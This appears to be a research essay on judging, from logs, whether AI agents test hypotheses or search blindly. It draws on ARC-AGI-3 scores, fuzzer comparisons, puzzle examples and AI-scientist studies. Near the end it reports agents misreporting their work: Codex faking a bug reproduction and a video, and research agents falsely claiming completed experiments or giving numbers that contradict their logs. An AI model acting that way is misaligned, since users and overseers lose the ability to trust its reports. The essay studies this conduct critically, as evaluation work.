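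The leading competition designs have moved far from the search agents of 2025. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, an agent that tests ideas about a game's rules with short batches of actions. It writes confirmed and ruled-out rules to files that remain available when its context window fills up. The agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder credits many parts of the system, including training and faster software, so the score does not measure what the record of ruled-out ideas contributed.

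Scores from different sets of games and harnesses are easy to confuse. The Decoder, for example, reported OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% beat Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but OpenAI's figure is for the public games, which are easier. *Algebraic World Model* (2026) reports 40.7% for Opus 5 on those games with the official harness. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, told The Decoder that different settings were acceptable if companies reported them clearly along with the cost.

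| System | Games | What the harness allowed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Official setup in March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Official harness | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Public | Official harness | 40.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Visible notes | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Retained reasoning and compaction | 99.9% |
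| Tufa Labs | Competition | Its own offline system | 72.56% |

### What the action count leaves out

Astra almost certainly did not beat these games by trying large numbers of moves in the games themselves, because the Foundation counts every such move and Astra made fewer than most people did.

Under the Foundation's definition, an action must affect the game, so the count leaves out "tool calls, reasoning steps, or retries within the model itself." An agent could consider 10,000 sequences of moves, reject 9,999 and enter the remaining one, and the benchmark would record a single efficient solution.

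Astra had the budget for much of this. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game. At an assumed price of $50 per million output tokens, $342 would buy at most 6.8 million tokens, enough to write 68,000 candidate plans per game if each takes 100 tokens. The true number must be lower, because some of the money went to reading the screens.

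ARC Prize also ran Astra with its reasoning effort set to "none", and it still scored 96.7%. That run cost $23,457, compared with $17,332 at the maximum setting, and the model could have worked through its options in its visible replies, so the score doesn't rule out a long internal search.

A defender of Astra can reply that internal search needs a model of the game to search in. Suppose that clicking a red square rotates a bar, and the player wins by lining up three bars. An agent that knows this can work out where a thousand different click sequences would leave the bars before it makes a move. Without the rule for clicks, it can't predict what a click will do, and it can learn that rule only from real moves, which the benchmark counts.

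Some direct evidence suggests that learning the rules is the harder part. *DiG-bench* compares two runs of Gemini on the same game. Gemini won seven of the eight levels in 1,558 steps when it was given the rules, and two in 1,039 steps when it wasn't. This is a single comparison, and the run without rules was shorter, but the result fits the idea that a model can plan much better once it knows how a game works.

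The agent in *Algebraic World Model* writes its model of the game as a program, as Rodionov's agent does. Using Claude Opus 5, it recorded 742 rules across the 25 public games and withdrew 143 of them as it revised its models. The researchers then tested some of the models on altered games. When they rearranged the tiles in one game, the models predicted the next layout correctly in all 4,160 cases. When they changed a rule in another, the models rejected all 4,031 of the resulting screen changes. A list of winning moves would have done neither because, unlike these models, it makes no general claims about how the game works.

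The same agent scored 99.9% on the public games, but in 22 of the 25 games, its official winning run came after earlier, uncertified sessions. Its efficiency in the official run therefore doesn't show how many actions it took to learn the game. This is another case of discarded attempts, so an observer should check that the action count starts with the agent's first contact with the game.

The defender's reply is partly convincing. If the rules were new to Astra, it must have learned them from a small number of moves. It could still have done this by internal search, generating a hundred possible rules and keeping the ones that fit the screens it had seen. But each observed move would then eliminate every rule that predicted a different result, along with all the plans that relied on those rules, which is much closer to hypothesis testing than to trying patches one by one.

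The weak point is the assumption that the rules were new. The Foundation tried to avoid existing games, but a developer could train a model on thousands of similar ones, and the model might then recognise a type of game after a few moves. Something like this may have happened with the earlier ARC puzzles. Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' standard colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the numbering.

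Human data can help check whether an agent learned a game's rules by playing. For some games, the Foundation estimated the fewest actions a player needs after fully understanding the rules. The gap between that number and the number a person takes on a first attempt is roughly how many actions the person used to learn the rules. If a level takes at least 20 actions and an agent finishes it in 21 on first contact, the agent used at most one action to find out how the level works, so it probably recognised or guessed the rules. If it takes 30 actions on levels that introduce new rules and close to the minimum on the others, it was more likely learning. Comparing Astra with the median person can't distinguish these cases, because the agent would beat a person who took 40 actions in either case.

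### The notes Astra kept

Astra carried knowledge from one move to the next in its notes. ARC Prize found that it had invented a compact notation for each game, somewhat like algebra. In a game with bars that the player can lengthen and turn, one note reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". The numbers 8 and 10 stand for the colours of two bars, and the note lists in order the changes to make. Another note links each operation to the position of the button that performs it. In a different game, Astra recorded the turn number, the player's position, the direction the player faced and whether the player was carrying anything.

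The graph-search program also keeps a record, but it stores screens and the actions tried on them, not what a button does in general. Astra's note links a button to an operation on every screen where the button appears, so a failure on one screen could count against the link on all of them. A note like this could therefore be a hypothesis, but the notes alone can't show whether it influenced Astra's moves.

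Astra built tools for each game when it ran in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run code. In a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat, a third to predict where the patrols would go, and a fourth to compare its predictions with what the game showed. ARC Prize lists search algorithms among Astra's tools, so Astra was searching, at least in this setting. But it searched inside a model of the game, and it checked that model against the game as it played.

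ARC Prize had expected AI agents to need many more actions than people, even in games the agents won. It says that brute-force methods still do, but that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it "understands" a game.

### A fuzzer and a language model look for the same flaws

Few real tasks have a human action count, but some have a well-developed form of blind search. Security researchers have long used fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs and check for crashes. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) compares a fuzzer called Fuzzilli with BigSleep, a bug finder based on a language model. Google runs both on V8, the part of the Chrome browser that executes JavaScript. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines. BigSleep runs once a day, reads the latest code changes and writes test programs to demonstrate any bugs it finds.

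Between April and September 2026, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37. The result depends heavily on how one counts. BigSleep filed more bug reports overall (441 to 316), but Fuzzilli filed more that were classed as vulnerabilities in Chrome's bug tracker (178 to 95). Many of the reports classed as vulnerabilities were duplicates or never led to a fix. To get the totals of 45 and 37, Groß excluded duplicates and intended behaviour and required at least one fix for each report.

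The two systems overlapped in 25% of the specific bugs they reported. Groß considers this an underestimate. One likely reason is that developers may fix a flaw found by one system before the other can find it. Project Zero, the Google team that made the comparison, estimated the overlap at about 60% in separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. On either figure, a substantial share of the flaws could be found by only one of the two systems, and Groß recommends using both.

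A low overlap does not prove that BigSleep works differently from a fuzzer, because two runs of the same fuzzer generate different inputs and so would also find different flaws. Suppose each run independently has a 40% chance of finding any given flaw. Both runs then find 16% of the flaws and at least one run finds 64%, so the overlap is 16/64, or 25%. If each run has a 75% chance, the overlap is 60%. Identical methods can therefore produce either of Groß's figures, and interpreting them requires knowing how much separate Fuzzilli runs overlap.

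A high overlap also would not show that the systems used the same method. Two systems that each found every flaw in V8 would overlap completely even if they worked differently, just as the two scheduling agents wrote identical patches.

The comparison is more useful for individual flaws. If Fuzzilli can also find a flaw, generated inputs are enough to reveal it, and BigSleep's success on that flaw is weak evidence of hypothesis testing. If months of fuzzing have missed a flaw, it is less likely that BigSleep found it by trying a few random inputs. But the miss doesn't show that finding the flaw requires reasoning, because Fuzzilli may not test the part of the software that contains it. Early on, BigSleep reported many configuration problems, such as a faulty mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. A fuzzer that generates JavaScript programs may never test those settings, however long it runs.

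An observer would learn more from the number of test programs BigSleep ran, including those that found nothing. Suppose BigSleep reads a code change, predicts that a certain program will crash V8, and is right on the first run. If Fuzzilli typically needs millions of inputs to reach the same crash, chance is a poor explanation unless almost all of BigSleep's other predictions fail. If BigSleep instead ran 5,000 variations of the program before one crashed V8, it may have chosen the right part of the code by reasoning and then found the flaw by trial and error.

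## Judge whether the agent chose informative tests

Action-efficiency scores show how many actions an agent took, but not what it could have learned from each one. An observer with the log can also judge whether each action was a good test. A small puzzle shows why the count isn't enough.

One of eight switches lights a lamp, and the other seven do nothing. A player can turn on any combination of switches, look at the lamp and try again. A player who tries one switch at random each time, and forgets which ones have failed, needs eight tries on average to light the lamp, while one who tries single switches without repeats needs 4.5.

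A player can also set all eight switches at once by tossing a coin for each. If the lamp lights, the working switch is among those that were on; otherwise it is among those that were off. After t tries, any given wrong switch has matched the working one every time with probability 1/2^t, so a perfect reasoner has ruled out all seven wrong switches with probability (1 − 1/2^t)^7. The average number of tries this player needs is the sum of 1 − (1 − 1/2^t)^7 over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, which is about 4.24. The fastest method, turning on half of the switches not yet ruled out each time, always takes three tries.

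| How the player picks a setting | What the player does with the result | Average tries |
|---|---|---|
| One switch at random | Forgets it | 8 |
| One untried switch | Rules out that switch | 4.5 |
| A coin toss for every switch | Rules out every switch that doesn't fit | 4.24 |
| Half of the remaining suspects | Rules out every switch that doesn't fit | 3 |

The coin tosser chooses tests at random but makes perfect use of the results, and needs about as many tries as someone who works through the switches one by one. A player who halves the suspects with each test but loses all its notes after the first or second try needs four or five tries, because it has to start again. An average of about 4.5 tries could therefore come from weak tests or from good tests whose results the player failed to use.

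### When no log can answer the question

Suppose someone rewires the lamp so that it lights for only one of the 256 possible settings of the eight switches. Each failure rules out one setting, and the untried settings all remain equally likely to work, so even a perfect reasoner can do no better than to try any one of them. Trial-and-error search without repeats and hypothesis testing both take 128.5 tries on average, and nobody could tell from a log which one the player used.

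An observer should therefore look at the environment before judging the agent. The observer can tell from the log whether the agent chose good tests only if the agent was free to choose among tests and some of them could have revealed more than others. The scheduling bug meets this condition because the agent can book any meeting. A task in which the agent can only submit complete answers and learn whether each passed is more like the rewired lamp.

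*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared 175 people with five models in a game that is mostly of this second kind. Players brewed potions by choosing ingredients in the right order, and learned only whether the whole recipe had worked. People often went through the possible recipes in the order the ingredients appeared on the screen, trying the first with the second, then the first with the third. They did this 13.36 times on average, though with wide variation, and no model showed a similar pattern.

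Molinaro and colleagues call this systematic hypothesis testing, but a failed recipe usually ruled out only itself, so the method was closer to orderly trial and error. Trying recipes in order reveals no more than trying them at random without repeats, but it means a person has to remember only the last recipe tried. The models could see their earlier attempts and didn't need this help, so the absence of the pattern is weak evidence about their method. The pattern also didn't appear when the models were shown a shorter history. Some potions shared parts of their recipes, and for those, a hypothesis about how recipes fitted together could have saved tries.

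### How much a test could reveal

Expected information gain measures how much a test should reduce uncertainty, averaged over its possible results. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley on measuring the information an experiment provides. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses the measure to choose experiments in biology. For a test x, it is

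EIG(x) = H(before) − average of H(after)

H is the entropy, in bits, of the probabilities assigned to the possible explanations, −Σ p log₂ p. The average weights each possible result by its probability.

With eight equally likely switches, the entropy H is 3 bits. If the player turns on one switch, the lamp has a 1/8 chance of lighting, which would leave no uncertainty. Otherwise seven suspects remain, with an entropy of 2.81 bits. The average entropy after the test is 2.46 bits, so the expected gain is 0.54 bits. Turning on four switches gains 1 bit. A coin-toss setting gains 0.90 bits on average at the first try, which is why the coin tosser does so well. Its later tries gain less, because when two suspects remain, a coin toss puts both switches in the same position half the time and gains nothing. With the rewired lamp, every setting gains only 0.037 bits at the start.

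The same calculation works for the scheduling bug. Suppose the Tokyo agent gives the Greenwich conversion a probability of 50%, a daylight-saving error 30% and a faulty date format 20%, and only the Greenwich explanation predicts that an 8 a.m. meeting in Tokyo will show up a day early. Booking that meeting has an expected information gain of 1 bit. Booking another evening meeting in New York gains nothing, because all three explanations predict that it will show up a day late.

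An observer should judge an agent's choice of test by how much information it was expected to provide, not by what it happened to reveal. For example, a player who lights the lamp with the first switch gains 3 bits only by luck.

An observer can check whether an agent wasted its results by giving the logged tests and results to a perfect reasoner and noting when it could first have known the answer. If the agent took seven tests and the reasoner needed only the first three, the agent made poor use of its results, but if the reasoner also needed all seven, the agent chose weak tests. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) uses a similar method for rewards, measuring how much a player could have earned by making the best use of everything the agent had discovered.

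These calculations need a list of possible explanations, which is easy to write for eight switches but not for a large program. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) treats exact calculation as intractable even for a guessing game with blocks and uses a sample of hypotheses instead. An observer can similarly write down five or ten plausible causes of a bug and check which ones a test would tell apart. The result depends on the list, which may omit the cause the agent was testing.

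A harness can also do the calculation and pick the tests. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, choosing the first experiment by explicit calculation yielded about 2.5 times as much information as the best model got when it was only prompted to choose. If the harness picked the tests, informative tests in the log are not evidence that the model would have chosen them on its own.

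### One change at a time

Scientists often change one thing at a time, which psychologists call the control-of-variables strategy. If a cook changes both the flour and the oven temperature and the bread improves, nobody can tell which change helped. An observer can easily look for this strategy in a log by comparing each test with the one before.

*Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (Knežević, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven models could discover hidden formulas, such as A + B/C, by setting the variables and seeing the result. Without guidance or examples, 21.63% of the labelled exploration steps changed exactly one variable, compared with 91.64% with guidance. The models were old, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, so the low figure may not apply to current ones. The guidance told the agents to change one variable at a time, so the high figure mainly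 shows that they could follow that instruction.

Most models did about as well without the step of writing down a hypothesis, although Qwen2.5-32B consistently did better with it. When given no examples, GPT-4o solved 16.1% of the formulas with the step and 21.8% without it. A written hypothesis in these logs was therefore poor evidence that writing it had helped the agent's inquiry.

Even when the researchers supplied readings from good tests, which changed one variable at a time, no model solved more than 26% of the formulas. Much of the difficulty must have been in working out what the results meant.

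Changing one thing at a time can also be the wrong strategy. In the switch puzzle, testing four switches together reveals nearly twice as much as testing one, because the player knows that only one of them works. Changing one variable at a time is more useful when several variables affect the result together, as in the formulas.

### Which objects start the machine?

In "blicket" experiments, which psychologists designed to study how children learn about causes, the best test depends on the hidden rule. A machine lights up when the player puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. The player must work out which objects are blickets and whether any one of them is enough (an "or" rule) or all of them must be present (an "and" rule). Under an "or" rule, an object that starts the machine on its own must be a blicket, but under an "and" rule with two blickets, every object fails when tested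 alone. Without further tests, a pair that works could still mean that only one of the two objects matters.

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the task to language-model agents in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*. The agents reliably identified "or" rules but failed on "and" rules. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (Alderete, Benthall and colleagues, 2026) summarises this result as a bias towards "or" rules, similar to the one found in human adults.

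*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared adults who chose their own tests with six models. Four objects and two kinds of rule gave 32 possible explanations. The study measured the information from each test as log₂ of the ratio of the number of possible explanations before the test to the number after it. The table shows how often four of the players found both the objects and the rule.

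| Player | "Or" rules solved | "And" rules solved | Average tests when an "and" rule was solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 | 11.2 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 10.4 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 8.0 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 | 7.5 |

On "and" rules, o4-mini failed three times out of four, but it looks like the most efficient player if only solved rules are counted. It may have stopped testing too early and sometimes guessed correctly. Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the best human explorers on "and" rules. But they define the best explorers as people with perfect accuracy, so no model could have been more accurate. GPT-5 solved a larger share of the "and" rules than people did overall, with slightly fewer tests.

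Another group of people proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's. With "and" rules, they picked the right objects only 12% of the time, compared with 45% for people who just watched and 69% for people who saw the results of their own tests. An informative test is useful only if whoever chose it sees the result. In an agent's log, an observer should check that the harness returned each test's result in full, since a shortened error message might leave out the line the agent needed.

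The harness may also determine the order of the tests. Alderete and colleagues built a harness that guides the model through testing single objects, testing combinations, reviewing the evidence and verifying a conclusion. They designed it partly for machines whose rule changes midway.

### Repeats and near-repeats

Repeating a setting in the switch puzzle reveals nothing, but repeating a noisy measurement can be worthwhile. For example, it makes sense to rerun a test suite that sometimes fails for reasons unrelated to the patch. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) gave five models a fixed budget for finding the best candidate in simulated laboratory experiments with noisy readings. Three used most of their budget retesting candidates, while one trusted single readings too readily on one of the datasets. The models that retested too much did so less when they were given a list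 of untried candidates, so some of their repeats came from a shortage of new ideas rather than a deliberate decision to check a result.

Under the win-stay lose-shift rule, an agent repeats a choice that worked and changes one that failed. It can do this without any idea of how the problem works. The 40-patch agent would be following the rule if it dropped patch 17 after a failure and tried the nearly identical patch 18. A shift after a failure is therefore not, by itself, evidence of hypothesis testing.

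*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines why small language models repeat a tool call they have just seen fail. It freezes an agent just after an error, such as a missing argument or a wrongly pluralised tool name, and measures which call it prefers to make next. A repeated call from a small model may therefore reflect a basic weakness in handling errors rather than a belief that the call should have worked.

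*Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) offers a practical rule for real logs. It labels a reasonable first failure as exploratory if the agent learns from it, and labels further attempts on the same branch as noise once that branch has been ruled out. Under this rule, patch 17 could count as exploration, but patches 18 to 25 would be noise.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) automated a similar judgement in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*. Their agents moved around a grid, seeing only a little of it at a time, to find tasks they had to complete in a certain order. A move counted as an error if no reasonable strategy would produce it, for example because it brought the agent no closer to an unexplored square or a task it could complete, or because the agent kept looping over squares it had already visited. Exploration errors occurred when the agent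 should have been looking for something new, and exploitation errors when it should have been using what it knew. Some moves counted as both.

Across 13 models, success rates fell almost linearly as the logarithm of the exploration error rate rose (R² = 0.947), but had almost no relationship with exploitation errors (R² = 0.006). The design of the task partly explains this, since an agent can't complete tasks it hasn't found. When the harness gave GPT-4.1 an organised record of the map and tasks, its exploration error rate fell from 0.297 to 0.053 and its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%, so many of its errors without the record probably came from losing track of earlier results.

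An agent with a low exploration error rate has avoided obvious waste, but it may not have tested hypotheses. A program that swept the grid row by row would make few such errors without using any hypothesis about where the tasks might be.

### Tests that expect a yes

An agent can avoid repeating tests and still choose uninformative ones. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" might propose 8-10-12 and then 20-22-24, get a yes each time and become confident. But both sets fit the real rule as well as the guess, so neither test can show which is right. Proposing 1-2-3 would, because it fits the real rule but not the guess.

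*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of the 29 people were right the first time they announced a rule. Those six had proposed an average of 1.79 tests that didn't fit their current guess for every one that did, compared with 0.24 for the others.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave similar puzzles to eleven models, counting versions with and without reasoning as separate models. The models often chose tests that fitted their guesses, and models that did this less often tended to solve more puzzles. Prompts adapted from psychology raised the success rate, on average, from 42% to 56% among the six versions that reasoned before answering. One was an instruction to propose numbers that were the opposite of the last test in some respect.

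A test can be informative even when the tester expects a yes, as later psychologists pointed out. Suppose the guess is "numbers that go up by two" but the rule is "even numbers that go up by two". Then 3-5-7 fits the guess but gets a no, which refutes the guess. The Tokyo agent also expected its prediction to come true, but its test was informative because the rival explanations predicted a different result.

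Counting the tests that contradict a guess can therefore mislead us about how well an agent tests its ideas. In the same study, Qwen3-32B solved 33% of the puzzles without reasoning and 41% with it, but its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

*Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) directly measures how informative an agent's tests are. In its game, players build scenes from coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule, such as "an odd number of pieces". Agents based on vision-language models, which read images as well as text, proposed scenes less informative than random ones. But random tests can be very informative, as the coin tosser in the switch puzzle shows, so a test can be less informative than a random one and still be useful.

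The rules of the game may also have encouraged uninformative tests. Players had to predict whether each scene would fit the hidden rule, and could guess the rule only after a correct prediction. A player could therefore earn a guess by choosing a scene with an obvious answer, but would learn little from it. People played under the same conditions and won 73% of their games, though on only six of the 28 rules. The agents without special knowledge of the game won at most 36%.

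An agent that keeps predicting its test results correctly may be choosing tests whose results it already knows. When a test separates two equally likely rules, nobody can predict the result better than half the time. People's predictions were right only 54% of the time. One type of agent predicted 76% to 81% of the scenes correctly, depending on the model, but won at most 27% of its games.

### A research agent's log

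Longer projects usually mix informative tests with trial and error. Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) followed one agent for about ten weeks as it designed a neural network for recognising images (*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*). The agent ran roughly 100 experiments, each changing one variable. When it adjusted a continuous setting such as the learning rate, it usually moved one step at a time until the results got worse, then went back. This is a parameter sweep, which the agent could do without knowing why one value was better than another.

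After a success, the agent almost always ran an ablation, an experiment that isolates a new component to see how much it contributed. Ablations mainly help explain an improvement the agent already has. The agent ran them without prompting, which makes them better evidence of hypothesis testing than the sweeps.

Other features of the log came from the harness. Its instructions required the agent to change one variable per experiment, so the consistent control of variables is weak evidence about the model. They also required the agent to keep a change if it beat the current best design and to undo it otherwise. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that this is hill climbing, a form of search that accepts only immediate improvements. An agent following this rule would look cautious and incremental even if it might have searched differently without it.

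Some of the caution probably came from the model too. After a bold experiment failed, it proposed safer ones for several turns, even when the instructions allowed another bold attempt. In the last phase, it wrote in its notes that it should move to a fundamentally different design, but then proposed another small variation. *Failing to Explore* (2026) describes a similar pattern without this kind of harness. Models searching for the highest point on a curve often settled near a local peak and did worse than simple programs that explored first. Safdar and Saadeldin studied only one run, so their division of responsibility between the model and the harness is a judgement.

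### When an agent is right to skip a test

The main objection to judging an agent by its tests is that it may run few informative ones because it already has a good idea of the answer. Suppose one of the eight switches is labelled "lamp", and the player thinks it has a 93% chance of being the right one and each of the others has a 1% chance. Trying the labelled switch first, and then the others in turn, takes 1.28 tries on average, compared with three for halving the set of possible switches each time.

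Trying the labelled switch is also the most informative test, with an expected gain of 0.37 bits. An observer who treated all eight switches as equally likely would calculate a gain of 0.54 bits for that test and 1 bit for a test that splits the switches in half, and would wrongly conclude that the player had chosen badly. The calculation should use what the agent had reason to believe at the time.

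Prior knowledge helps some agents explore. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, found that models could suggest good candidates from a large set of options when the options had meaningful descriptions. Park and colleagues compared grids whose tasks were meaningless codes with grids whose tasks were steps in cooking pasta. GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% with the codes to 45% with the cooking steps. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25% and made more exploration errors with the cooking steps, so familiar names may also lead an agent to stop exploring too soon.

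Meaningless names are therefore one way to allow for the objection, since an agent that can't rely on a label has to learn from its tests. But the result may not apply to ordinary work, where doing the job well includes using prior knowledge.

How long a test takes also matters. If the Tokyo agent needs one minute to book a meeting and 15 to check a wrong patch, booking the meeting first saves time on average only if the Greenwich idea has more than a 1-in-15 chance of being wrong. An agent that is 95% sure of the idea should skip the test and write the patch, unless a wrong patch would do other harm.

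A poor test doesn't prove that the agent lacked a good hypothesis. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that agents in grid worlds often held relevant information more reliably than they acted on it.

The most useful part of the log often comes after a confident guess fails. If the labelled switch does not light the lamp, the other seven are equally likely, and the player no longer has a reason to skip tests. A player who then turns on three or four of them together is choosing informative tests, while one who tries them one at a time is not. If the confident guess succeeds, the log contains no such evidence, and the observer should leave the method undecided instead of calling it trial and error.

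## Check whether the stated hypotheses guided the actions

A transcript often includes the agent's explanation of what it was doing. The Tokyo agent, for example, wrote that the scheduling program converts every meeting to Greenwich time before it reads the date. An explanation like this is a stated hypothesis, whether or not it affects what the agent does next. An observer can count it as evidence of hypothesis testing only if there is some sign that the agent would have acted differently without it.

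### Why a written hypothesis is weak evidence

An agent can choose an action first and explain it afterwards. This can happen even when the explanation comes first in the transcript, because the model may have settled on a patch before it began to write.

The explanation may also just follow the usual form of scientific writing. Language models learn from many scientific papers, which usually give a hypothesis, then a test, then a conclusion, even if the researchers worked in a different order. If someone had asked the 40-patch agent for a report, it could have written "we hypothesised that the conversion happened too early" about the one patch that passed.

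An agent may also write down an idea and then ignore it, as Safdar and Saadeldin's research agent did with its note about trying a fundamentally different design.

The absence of a written hypothesis is weak evidence too. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models*, labelled each sentence that 15 models wrote while solving 100 mathematics problems. In seven models whose reasoning was visible, 9% to 14% of the text explored tentative ideas. In three reasoning models that showed only their final answers, the figure was below 1%, but those models may have explored just as much in their hidden reasoning.

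### Four checks on a transcript

An observer can ask four questions about any hypothesis in a transcript:

- Did the agent write the prediction before it saw the result?
- Could the test have failed?
- Did a failure change what the agent did next?
- Did the agent really run the test it reported?

The harness's timestamps are the best evidence of whether the prediction came first. The order of a final report shows very little, because the agent can write it in any order. The records are often missing. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions the papers' authors had proposed. The required records included a timestamped plan, written before the evaluation runs, and logs of each training run. Of the agents' 135 papers, 128 came with inadequate files or records. An early prediction can still mislead if someone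 picked the transcript from many because its prediction came true.

An observer can judge whether a test could have failed by estimating how likely the result would have been if the hypothesis were wrong. The Tokyo test passes this check because the rival explanations predicted a different result. Predicting that the program would start without an error would not pass, because that is equally likely whether or not the Greenwich idea is right.

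Some tests can't detect the failure that matters. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, Claude Fable 5 planned to run a set of experiments at two settings, but its launch script left out four of them at one setting. The model then used the list in that script to write a program that checked whether all the experiments had finished. The program reported 41 out of 41 complete. It could not have found the four missing experiments because it didn't use the original plan.

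When a prediction fails, the agent's next step should change in a way that fits the failure. If the Tokyo prediction had failed and the agent had then tried another patch that moved the time conversion, that would have suggested it had learned nothing from the test. If every prediction in a transcript succeeds, the observer can't apply this check without rerunning the agent with different evidence.

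Many readers would not think to ask whether the agent really ran the test. In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, the programmer Luu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and wrote that it had confirmed this with a test. When Luu asked for a video, Codex produced one that showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that Codex had faked the reproduction in the video, using an artificial browser environment it had built.

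This problem is common in longer projects. Lee and colleagues found that 114 of the 135 papers failed a strict integrity check, in which a single violation was enough to fail a paper. In 68 papers the agent falsely claimed to have completed some of the work, and in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence. The rates varied widely between agents. GPT-6 Astra made false claims of completed work in one of its 15 papers, while Kimi K3 did so in 12. Astra also graded the papers, including its own, so the grading may have favoured it.

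### A study of AI scientists

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to apply questions like these to transcripts. It covers more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks in eight areas of science. Some tasks had a well-defined procedure, such as running a molecular simulation or training a model to predict a material's properties. Others required the agent to work out something hidden. In one, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents and doing flame tests, with a limited amount of sample. In another, it had to infer the layout of a resistor network from measurements. Planning how to synthesise a molecule from commercially available chemicals fell between these two types.

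The agents used three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, each in two simple harnesses. Each run allowed 20 to 40 model calls, depending on the task. The agents did well on the guided procedures, but even the best combination of model and harness scored below 60% on the hardest versions of the ion task and a task about molecular structure.

To study the reasoning, Ríos-García and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps in a sample of transcripts as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on. The model then linked related steps, such as a hypothesis to the test that addressed it, or a result to the judgment it informed. Hypotheses with no link to a test counted as untested claims, and results with no link to anything later counted as ignored evidence.

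Agents ignored evidence in 68% of the transcripts and left a claim untested in 53%. They never revised a hypothesis in 71%, and revised one in response to contrary evidence in only 26%. In 7%, they tested a single hypothesis in several independent ways. The table shows the share of each model's transcripts in which each pattern appeared at least once.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
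|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored a result | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Left a hypothesis untested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Revised a hypothesis after contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |

In one transcript, an agent proposed a molecule and simulated its spectrum, which had a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured spectrum had a signal from only three. The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", but then dismissed the mismatch as a simulation error and submitted that molecule anyway. Another agent retrieved a list of 20 possible molecules that included the correct one, but didn't use the list and instead tried other structures by trial and error.

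The 68% figure counts transcripts with at least one ignored result, so it can be high even when agents ignore few of their results. If an agent ignores 5% of its results, a run with 20 results has a 64% chance of including at least one ignored result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 performed best but also had the highest rate of such transcripts, possibly because it tended to make the most tool calls.

The labelling rules also push the figure up. Every tool output counted as evidence, including any routine messages that needed no response. Claude was told to leave out any link it was unsure of, and it read only 20 messages at a time, so it could miss a result that the agent used much later. The figure was highest on the procedural tasks (82%) and lowest on the tasks that required hypotheses (60%), as we would expect if many of the ignored results were routine.

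Three experts who reviewed 25 of the transcripts agreed with 95.7% of Claude's labels and links. They seem to have marked existing labels as correct or incorrect, which would not reveal links that Claude missed. The paper's appendix also gives a second set of rates, including 88% for ignored evidence in both Claude and GPT-4o, which conflict with those in its own table.

The 71% figure also needs careful reading, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had no reason to revise it. The rate of unresolved contradictions, 8% to 24% depending on the model, is a better measure of how often agents kept a belief despite evidence against it. The study gives good reason to doubt that these agents consistently tested hypotheses, but it doesn't show that they disregarded most of what they found.

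### Starting an agent partway through

Ríos-García and colleagues also tested whether a good start would help an agent. They ran each task 15 times and saved the transcripts, then began new runs by replaying either the first one or two steps of an old run or all but its last one or two. The harness reran the replayed tool calls, so the new run continued from a real state.

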